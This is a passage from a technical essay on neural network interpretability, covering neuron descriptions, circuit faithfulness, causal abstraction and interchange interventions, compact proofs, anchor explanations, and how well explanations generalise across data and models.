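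The comparison of 42 components with 2,782 neurons favors the components, because principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variation. The size of the gap still shows how widely AlexNet spreads its information over neurons. The removal test is better evidence that the components matter to the network, because their definition doesn't guarantee that removing them lowers accuracy.

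Dey and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the components by showing 22 participants two rows of pictures for each component or neuron. One row was ordered along its direction, and the other had the same pictures in random order. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons. This shows that people could see a gradual change, but they didn't have to name it or use it for anything.

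An older experiment on AlexNet is more favourable to neurons. *Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information. The mixtures matched 80 per cent fewer visual concepts than the original units. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that for most concepts a single unit was a better match than a weighted combination of units. Neurons are therefore much better than random directions for finding nameable concepts, even though they are an inefficient way to summarise a whole layer.

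Longer descriptions can cover more of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as a large amount of "snow" plus a smaller amount of "dog", and fit the weights to all its activations instead of only the highest. They tested each description by replacing the neuron's activations with the ones it predicted and checking how closely the network's results matched the original ones. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones on this test.

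La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use logical formulas instead, such as "(Cat AND White) OR Dog". They divide a neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and find a formula for each. Users choose the list of concepts, so they can look for what matters in their field. But when La Rosa and Gilpin applied the method to 512 neurons in a scene classifier, only a fifth to a third of the activations in each range fell within the parts of the image that matched the formula. Each formula contained at most three concepts. Longer formulas would probably cover more of the activations, but five of them for one neuron would be hard to read.

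### Does it answer a question anyone has?

A correct and complete description of which inputs activate a neuron doesn't explain what the network does as a result. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. A developer trying to fix the model's capitalisation needs to know which, but "activates on full stops" fits both. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a review of the field, treats what activates a component and what effects it has as two separate things to explain.

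Suppose a bank's loan model refuses everyone from one postcode, and a neuron in it is correctly described as activating for exactly those applicants. A refused applicant who needs to reduce a debt learns nothing from this description. An auditor gets a useful clue, but the description doesn't show that the model refuses these people. The test with paired applications shows this without looking at any neurons. The description is most useful to the developer who has to remove the rule, because it gives them a place to start looking, but they must still change the neuron's activation and see whether the decisions change.

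The number of neurons makes the problem worse. Even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has more than 300,000. Describing them is no longer the main difficulty. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated that an open model could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But nobody can read 1.5 million descriptions, so someone with a question about one decision would need a way to find the few relevant ones.

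The case that neuron descriptions don't answer people's questions rests more on argument than on experiments. The studies by Dey and colleagues and Colin and colleagues tested whether people could recognise patterns, not whether recognising them helped anyone do a job. OpenAI's remark that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting is its researchers' own judgement, but it carries some weight because interpretability researchers are the people most likely to find a neuron interesting.

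### Who does use neurons?

Explanations of single neurons do serve researchers who trace circuits, and recent studies suggest that neurons suit this work better than many of these researchers had assumed. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each neuron's influence on the choice, took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and tested it on sentences they had held back.

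Their test uses the difference *m* between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. They measured it for the whole model, *m*(*M*), and for the circuit alone, *m*(*C*), with every other neuron fixed at its average activation. They also measured it with all neurons fixed at their averages, *m*(∅). The circuit's faithfulness is:

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

If the three values are 5 for the model, 4.5 for the circuit and 0 for the averages, the faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also measured what they call completeness by fixing the circuit at its averages instead and letting the rest of the model run. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot do the task on its own.

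A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures and was about as small as one built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they measured neurons at a layer's output, where the activations have already been mixed together. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about a hundred times smaller.

Arora and colleagues also studied a task in which the model names the capital of the state where a given city lies. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by changing those neurons. These circuits are groups of neurons, so the result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' failure to find a single influential neuron. The researchers also explained neurons in a different way, choosing them by their measured effect on the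 answer and not by a description of what activates them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many learned features are really single neurons. They studied 13 transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate the calculations of a layer of neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, features that closely matched one neuron made up 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, depending on model size. The remaining features varied more between training runs, which suggests that they depend partly on chance, not only on the network they are supposed to explain.

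Shabalin and Piotrowski also confirm in newer language models that a neuron's weaker activations are harder to interpret. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they did worse when the test covered the whole range. Neurons also missed very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the neuron and the feature that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature activated on the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases and the neuron in almost none. A researcher tracing a circuit can therefore often use neurons, but someone searching a model for one narrow concept may need learned features.

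Shabalin and Piotrowski also used neurons to investigate a behavior a developer might want to change. They gave a Gemma model a prompt based on impossible arithmetic puzzles and a user who keeps rejecting its answers, which can lead the model to express distress. They then traced the neurons involved, and some had clear links to apology or distress. However, the researchers had used another language model to filter the candidates for those themes, so the resulting list shows little of what else the neurons in the circuit were doing.

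## What is lost when an explanation becomes more abstract?

Explanations of single neurons are too detailed for most people, so it makes sense to describe a network in larger units, such as the steps of an algorithm. "It adds the first two numbers and then the third" is easier to follow than a table of activations. But any such description leaves out detail, and it may also be false. The most common test of abstract explanations can detect that a description is false, but not that it leaves something out.

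### What an abstraction discards

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. The complicated model is the network, with its thousands of neurons, and the simple one, called the high-level model, has a few variables that people can name. In the basic version of the theory, each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of neurons, and changing the variable must have the same effect as the corresponding change to those neurons. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined this relation, known as constructive abstraction, in 2019.

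*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a general statement of the theory, breaks constructive abstraction down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network in which all three occur. The network receives two pairs of numbers and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or both contain unequal ones. Two neurons compare the numbers in the first pair, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

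- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

Both neurons are zero if the numbers are equal, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The high-level model merges the two neurons into a single variable with the values "same" and "different". The pair (5, 2) produces activations of 3 and 0, and the pair (1, 8) produces 0 and 7, but both count as "different". The high-level model also drops the network's next layer, so it no longer shows which number is larger or by how much. The task doesn't depend on either, so someone who wants to know how the network compares the pairs loses nothing they need.

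### Swapping values between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the theory into a method for testing explanations of trained networks. They introduce it with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose someone proposes that the network first calculates *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The test has three steps:

1. Write the proposal as a high-level model with the variable *S*.
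2. Choose a location *L* in the network, such as a group of neurons in one layer, that might hold *S*.
3. Run both models on a base input and a source input. In each model, copy the value from the source run into the base run (*S* in the high-level model, the activations at *L* in the network) and compare the outputs.

The third step is called an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which the high-level model predicts the exact output that the swap should produce.

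Both models output 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3). For the source input (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9. Copying this value into the base run of the high-level model gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 after the swap.

A single match proves little. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in the base input, so replacing any two of them adds 6. The source input (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

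| What location *L* holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 10 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the two models give the same output. For a set *D* of pairs of base inputs *b* and source inputs *s*:

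accuracy = (number of pairs in *D* for which *N*(*b*, *L* ← *s*) = *H*(*b*, *S* ← *s*)) / (number of pairs in *D*)

*N*(*b*, *L* ← *s*) is the network's output on the base input after the swap at *L*, and *H*(*b*, *S* ← *s*) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. If the two outputs match for 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.90.

This score measures faithfulness, but it doesn't show where the explanation fails. The ten failures might be scattered, or they might all involve large numbers, for which the network uses another procedure. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise the same problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They ask whether an explanation is mostly right when 70 per cent of swaps succeed, or whether it could be completely misleading.

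Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained to compare pairs, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the high-level model. The researchers found a match after rotating the axes along which they measured the activations, so that each axis could combine several neurons. A method called distributed alignment search learns this rotation without changing the network. It trains the new axes so that swapping activations between inputs along some of them produces the outputs that the high-level model predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to study how Llama reasons about concepts that run in a cycle, and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

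### A perfect score for an empty explanation

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested several high-level models of its computation at each layer. In some of these models, the layer held a single number, and in others it held the sum of two. One model specified only that the layer held *a* + *b* + *c* and that the network then output this total.

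This last model scored perfectly at every layer, including the early ones, where the network had not yet added anything. This happens because a large enough swap replaces all the network's information about the base input. If (4, 5, 6) replaces all of (1, 2, 3), the output is 15, as the model predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it doesn't describe how the network gets from the numbers to their total.

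The more informative models scored well only in some layers. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had finished the sum. Between those layers, all of these models were only partly accurate. The best of the three partial sums was *a* + *b*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to *c* when it processes *b*.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's strength as well as its faithfulness. They let an explanation use different high-level models for different inputs, and define its strength as the proportion of inputs it doesn't assign to the trivial model. An explanation that describes the steps for 600 of 1,000 inputs and uses the trivial model for the other 400 has a strength of 0.6.

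In a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions, there was a trade-off between how many inputs a model covered and how often the swaps succeeded. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, no single model in one comparison covered more than half of the inputs. When they accepted an accuracy of 0.8, every model covered all of them. Combining models reduced the trade-off, and one combination covered 75 per cent of the inputs with no failed swaps.

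But a combination is harder to use. The method groups inputs by how well swaps between them work, so the groups may not follow any rule a person could state. Someone with a new input might not know which model applies to it.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Another problem is that if the search for a match may use any mapping between activations and variables, however complicated, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that performs it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this, assuming that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm. The proof also assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some set of activations leading to each possible output.

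Suppose someone claims that the adding network first calculates *T* = *c* − *a* and then outputs *T* + 2*a* + *b*. This gives the right total, but nobody would expect a network to work that way. Swapping *T* from the source input (4, 6, 9) into the run on the base input (1, 2, 3) should produce 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Since each input leaves a unique pattern of activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify both inputs from their patterns, calculate the answer, 9, and replace the activations with some that make the network output it. The swap then succeeds because the mapping has done the arithmetic.

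Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model had one variable for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, it fitted even networks with random weights almost perfectly, though they couldn't do the task. Since the explanation fits these networks before training, it can't be an account of what they learned.

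One response is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The proof then no longer applies, and in the experiment with names, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the network's performance during training. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which they do not, while Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a variable with a causal role non-linearly. If networks sometimes store variables non-linearly, a linear search will miss them.

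Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which one direction encodes whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but a search can make it look as if it does.

Suppose the gender value *g* is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The number value *n* is −1 for both, because both are singular, and the model writes "are" only if *n* is above zero. The search may replace *g* and *n* with two new axes, their sum and their difference:

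| | *g* | *n* | *g* + *n* | *g* − *n* | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| Base after swapping in the source's *g* + *n* | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

The swap changes the verb, although both sentences originally had the same one, because it carries the difference in gender into the direction for number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that agreement under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

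Geiger and colleagues respond to the original proof differently. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits it, even through a complicated mapping, because the mapping provides a way to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. People almost always want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than only how it behaves on a fixed list of inputs, and a far-fetched mapping is unlikely to help them predict that.

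The 2025 experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of sentences and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Their near-perfect scores came from tests where the same names could appear in both the training and test sentences. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also report how flexible the mapping was, whether the same search succeeds on an untrained network, and whether the match survives a real change in the inputs.

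Even an abstract explanation that matches the network perfectly may not help a developer who needs to repair something. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where in the network each high-level variable is represented.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

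Compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024, are another way to test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a program that examines the network's weights and proves that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. They then judge the explanation by how tight the bound is, meaning how close it is to the network's real accuracy, and how compact the proof is, meaning how little computation it needs.

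A network that adds three numbers from 1 to 10 might get 980 of the 1,000 possible inputs right. Running it on all 1,000 would prove this. The bound on its accuracy, 98 per cent, is as tight as possible, but the proof is long and requires no understanding of the network.

Now suppose that the network has two parts. The first receives *a* and *b* and passes a single activation to the second, which also receives *c*. The proposed explanation is that this activation represents *a* + *b*, with one standard value for each sum. A shorter proof can use it:

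1. For each of the 100 pairs of *a* and *b*, check whether the first part produces the standard value for their sum. Suppose 95 pairs pass.
2. For each of the 19 possible sums and 10 values of *c*, check whether the second part turns the standard value into the right total. Suppose all 190 combinations pass.

These 290 checks guarantee the right answer for 95 × 10 = 950 inputs. The proof has to count the remaining 50 as errors, although the network gets 30 of them right, so its bound is 95 per cent. This is slightly looser than before but takes less than a third of the work. The reduction in work grows quickly with larger numbers. For numbers from 1 to 100, the same approach needs 29,900 checks instead of a million.

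If the explanation were false and only 40 of the 100 pairs produced the standard value, the bound would fall to 40 per cent. The trivial explanation that the network adds three numbers would also do badly, because the proof would still require running all 1,000 inputs. Compact proofs can therefore penalise empty explanations as well as false ones, whereas interchange intervention accuracy does not penalise empty ones.

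According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. But nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger networks, in which many small interactions between features add up. A compact proof also isn't necessarily easy to read, since compactness measures how much work a computer must do. The benefit to non-experts may be the guarantee itself, which they can rely on without understanding the explanation behind it, provided they trust whoever checked the proof.

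### When leaving things out is an improvement

The compact proof was simpler but somewhat less accurate. Many philosophers of science doubt that abstraction always reduces accuracy in this way. In one standard example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was scarlet" is a more detailed explanation than "the card was red", but a worse one, because it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card.

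Michael Strevens has developed this idea into a general account, in which an explanation should contain only what made a difference to the event it explains. James Woodward's account emphasises what would have happened if things had been different. Geiger and colleagues adopt Woodward's approach for neural networks. They hold that explaining a behaviour means identifying the causes that make a difference to it, answering "what if" questions about it, and making some control possible.

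Which details make a difference depends on the question. The loan applicant's income minus debt was 15, and the bank required 20. The exact figure of 15 is irrelevant to why the bank refused the loan, because 12 or 19 would have led to the same result. But the applicant needs it to work out how much debt to pay off.

Leaving out detail can improve an explanation, but only for people whose questions don't depend on that detail. Leaving it out doesn't make the explanation false. One way to tell an omission from a falsehood is to add the missing detail and see whether the original statement has to change.

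Suppose a network that adds three numbers always gives the right total but has memorised its answers to 50 of the 1,000 possible inputs. The explanation "It outputs the sum of the three numbers" omits the whole procedure, but it remains true when someone adds the procedure. "It adds *a* and *b* first" is false for the memorised inputs, so someone who learns about them has to correct it, for example to "For 950 inputs, it adds *a* and *b* first". The corrected sentence is slightly longer, but it is true and still fairly abstract.

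Interchange intervention accuracy can penalise only the false sentence, not the purely abstract one, which is why the trivial model scored perfectly. A user who sees only the scores might choose the least informative explanation.

### When a falsehood is useful

Some philosophers go further and defend explanations that are false. Scientists often use idealisations, which are assumptions they know to be untrue. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that take up no space. Angela Potochnik argues that idealisations help limited human minds see causal patterns that a fully accurate description would obscure. Catherine Elgin argues that a falsehood can contribute to understanding if it draws attention to a feature that the real system shares. Will Fleisher has applied this kind of defence to explainable AI. If a simplified model of a network is an idealisation, its inaccuracy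 is not in itself an objection, just as it would not be in physics.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the less accurate description may explain more. Imagine a network that judges almost perfectly whether two shapes are the same, but gets one pair of different shapes wrong. An exact description would include this exception as part of the algorithm, so the error would be just another step. A simpler algorithm without the exception doesn't quite fit the network, but it lets us say that the network's answer is wrong because it mistook two different shapes for the same one.

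This defence works best when people know they are using an idealisation and roughly where it fails. Engineers know that real gases depart from the ideal gas law at high pressure, and they have better equations for those conditions. The bank's published rule, "Income minus debt must be at least 20", is also right in most cases. Someone who only wanted to estimate how many loans the bank will approve could treat it as an idealisation. But the 40 people refused because of their postcode don't know that the rule fails for them, and they have no better rule to use.

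The idealisation must also not be false about anything that matters for its purpose. The published rule meets this condition for someone estimating the number of loans, but not for those 40 applicants. Fleisher's comparison with physics answers the objection that an explanation must match the network in every respect, but someone still has to check whether each simplification is harmless for each group of users.

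### Which details are worth keeping?

Researchers sometimes have to choose between explanations that both look sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two studies that appeared to explain the same model correctly but described incompatible mechanisms. To make such choices less subjective, they propose an explanatory virtues framework, a list of qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

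| Tradition | Main virtues |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Fits the data; makes precise predictions; explains many observations together |
| Kuhnian | Is consistent, simple and fruitful, meaning that it works on data it wasn't made for |
| Deutschian | Is open to refutation; is hard to vary |
| Nomological | Appeals to general laws |

An explanation must first be a causal account of the model's own parts that evidence could refute. Among explanations that meet this requirement, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They find that current methods neglect simplicity, general laws and the ability to explain many observations together. In their view, circuit studies tend to explain one behaviour at a time without examining how a circuit's parts contribute to other behaviours. They consider compact proofs promising because these take many explanatory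 virtues into account. However, their ratings of methods are their own judgements, and the virtues are meant to indicate truth rather than usefulness to a particular person.

The idea of being hard to vary bears most directly on abstraction, because it gives a rule for when a detail is worth including. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *E* hard to vary if no small edit would increase this quantity:

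log *Acc*(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

*Acc*(*E*) is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data, and *k*(*E*) is its complexity, for instance its length in bits. An extra detail is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the length.

The bank's published rule was right about 960 of 1,000 decisions. If it also states that it is right 96 per cent of the time, it gives a probability of 0.96 to each of those decisions and 0.04 to each of the other 40. With logarithms to base 2, so that both terms are in bits, the fit is:

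960 × log₂ 0.96 + 40 × log₂ 0.04 ≈ −242

Adding the postcode exception makes every decision certain, which raises this term to 0. The exception is worth including if it takes fewer than 242 bits to state, and "except in postcode 4417" takes 184 (23 characters at eight bits each). A different measure of complexity would give a different figure, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has not agreed on which to use.

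The result also depends on how many people an exception affects. If the bank's rule were wrong about only one applicant in 1,000, correcting it would improve the fit by about 11 bits, which is less than it takes to write two characters. The explanation would then score better under the formula without the exception, even though the exception is the only part this applicant needs.

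## How far does an explanation hold beyond the cases it came from?

A global explanation, such as a rule describing how a bank decides on applications, should let people predict any decision. But if the rule is right about 999 of 1,000 applicants, it is no use to the one it gets wrong. A letter could give that applicant the real reason, but it would be a local explanation, which nobody else could rely on because it may not apply even to similar cases.

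Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, showed how people can misapply local explanations. LIME, their earlier feature-attribution method, gives each word in a film review a positive or negative weight. In a review that calls a film "not bad", "not" gets a positive weight because it helps make the review favourable. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will expect the wrong result. The weights may be accurate for the first review, but a reader can't tell from them which other reviews they apply to.

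Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed explaining decisions with rules, which they called anchors. An example is "If the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will call it positive." If either word is missing, the reader knows that the rule doesn't apply. Two numbers describe a rule *A* that explains the model's output *f*(*x*) for a case *x*:

- precision = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *A*)
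- coverage = P(*z* satisfies *A*)

Here *z* is a randomly altered version of *x*, such as the same sentence with some words replaced. The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each rule's precision by running the model on altered inputs. It then chooses the rule with the highest coverage among those that very probably reach a precision of 95 per cent.

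Extra conditions can raise precision, but they reduce coverage. For a man whom one model only just classified as earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his age, race, marital status and occupation, so it came close to describing one person. Other researchers have accepted less precision for more coverage. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), rules whose precision was mostly 0.8 to 0.9 covered more cases than anchors did when the model was complex.

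### Precision or coverage?

Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications, and we have two rules for predicting its decisions. The narrow rule, "Homeowners with no debts get a loan," covers 5 per cent of applicants and is 98 per cent accurate on them. The broad rule, "Anyone who earns at least 20,000 gets a loan," covers 90 per cent and is 80 per cent accurate on them.

| Rule | Applicants covered | Right | Wrong | No answer |
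|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 49 | 1 | 950 |
| Broad | 900 | 720 | 180 | 100 |

A debt adviser deciding which clients to encourage to apply can use the broad rule if a mistake only means that a client fills out a form for nothing. Someone about to sign a contract for a car they can't afford without the loan needs the narrow rule. If that rule doesn't cover them, they should wait for the bank's decision.

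Suppose someone who makes many predictions gains 1 for each right one and loses *c* for each wrong one. The narrow rule then scores 49 − *c* and the broad rule 720 − 180*c*, so the broad rule is better if *c* is below about 3.7. If *c* is above 4, the broad rule is worse than making no predictions.

An auditor can't rely on either rule, because the narrow one gives no information about 950 applicants and the broad one's 180 errors might all involve people from the same postcode. A developer could start with the broad rule and study its errors to find out what else the model is doing.

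Ribeiro and colleagues found the same trade-off in people. They asked 26 students to predict a model's decisions about new cases and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. These are the results for a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, after the students saw one explanation or none. The last two columns are approximate because they are products of averages.

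| Explanation | Cases attempted | Right when attempted | Right, out of all cases | Wrong, out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 36% |
| LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28% |
| Anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 43% | 0% |

Students who saw an anchor gave no more right answers than they would have without an explanation, but they stopped giving wrong ones. LIME led to more right answers and many more wrong ones. Anchors' advantage in precision didn't last after a second explanation, when LIME users were right 89.9 per cent of the time and anchor users 87.4 per cent. All the students had taken or were taking a course in machine learning, so the results may not hold for other users.

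An anchor's precision also depends on how the researchers alter the inputs. Their altered sentences had the same length as the original, so a search that starts from a four-word review would never test "The first hour was not bad, but the rest was unbearable", even though that sentence satisfies the rule about "not" and "bad".

### Descriptions that change with the data

Researchers usually describe neurons without stating the range of text for which the description holds. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, an early language model. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

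Each of these patterns would have made a convincing description if the researchers had used only one data set. Across four data sets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in the space of activations looked just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 82 per cent of random directions and 80 per cent of neurons, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

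Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each data set occupies its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common, but they are different sentences in each data set. They advise testing every description on several data sets. They annotated only 25 neurons, but the problem could affect any description based on top examples from a single source.

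Features from sparse autoencoders can also fail to activate on new text similar to their known examples, though most do well. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten texts similar to 15 excerpts that activated a feature, then measured how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features in Google's Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

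Flaws in the new texts don't explain the failures. Human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83 per cent of real activating excerpts. The 6 per cent failure rate may understate the rate for features in general, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude most features first, including rare ones and those that didn't respond to shortened excerpts. A developer who finds a feature for harmful requests can't assume that it responds to all of them, even if every example looks right.

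### Circuits found on one kind of sentence

Researchers usually look for a circuit using similar sentences, often generated from templates. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether such circuits work for other versions of the same task. One of their four tasks lists objects and the boxes they are in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. The variants changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter.

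The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93, close to the perfect score of 1. Its faithfulness fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

Searching with more varied prompts can hide an explanation's failure to generalize. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and looked for one circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, whereas a circuit found on addition alone had scored −0.17 on boxes. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from the circuits found on each task separately. It was faithful to both tasks because it contained two mechanisms, so a high score on a broad data set doesn't show that one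 explanation covers everything in it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are more pessimistic in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no connections in common. They doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers all the countless ways people can express a task.

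*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), another study of agreement, found a circuit that did work on other templates and on natural sentences. It scored 81 to 88 per cent on most altered versions of one template, compared with 83 per cent on the original, but failed when an adverb came before the verb.

The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Wu and colleagues measured whether circuits consist of the same connections, whereas the other study tested whether one circuit still works. In Rai and colleagues' data, pairs of circuits that worked in both directions shared no more connections than pairs that worked in only one. Different connections are therefore weak evidence that an explanation fails on new sentences, so researchers have to test the circuit on those sentences directly. Also, not every change of wording matters. *Judge Circuits Explain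 Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction changed a circuit about as much as drawing new examples did.

A circuit that doesn't carry over to new cases can be a useful warning. According to *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), when a model's arithmetic circuit doesn't carry over to a new format, such as word problems, its arithmetic ability doesn't either. It is less certain that the ability carries over whenever the circuit does.

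### Other training runs and other models

An explanation may also fail to hold for another model, or even for the same model trained again from different random starting weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads, parts of a language model that draw on earlier words when it processes the current one. He looked for heads that attend to the previous word in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models.

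Such heads appeared in all the models after roughly 1,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous word. The larger models developed this behaviour somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' position varied much more between models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same contrast for heads that help a Pythia model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word.

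The statement "Models of this kind develop a head that attends to the previous word" therefore generalises much better than "Head 1 in layer 3 attends to the previous word." Someone who wants to know how language models work in general can use the first statement, but a developer who has to change a particular head must find it in each model. Trott's models also shared training data, so his results are weaker evidence about models from different companies.

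Researchers can extract different features from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating features as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

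### Which evidence supports which claim?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many of these failures were predictable, because researchers had claimed more than their evidence supported. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions and apply them to a model that refuses harmful requests:

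| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Certain activations occur when the model refuses | Refusal can be predicted from these activations | These activations cause refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new attacks |
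| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other requests |

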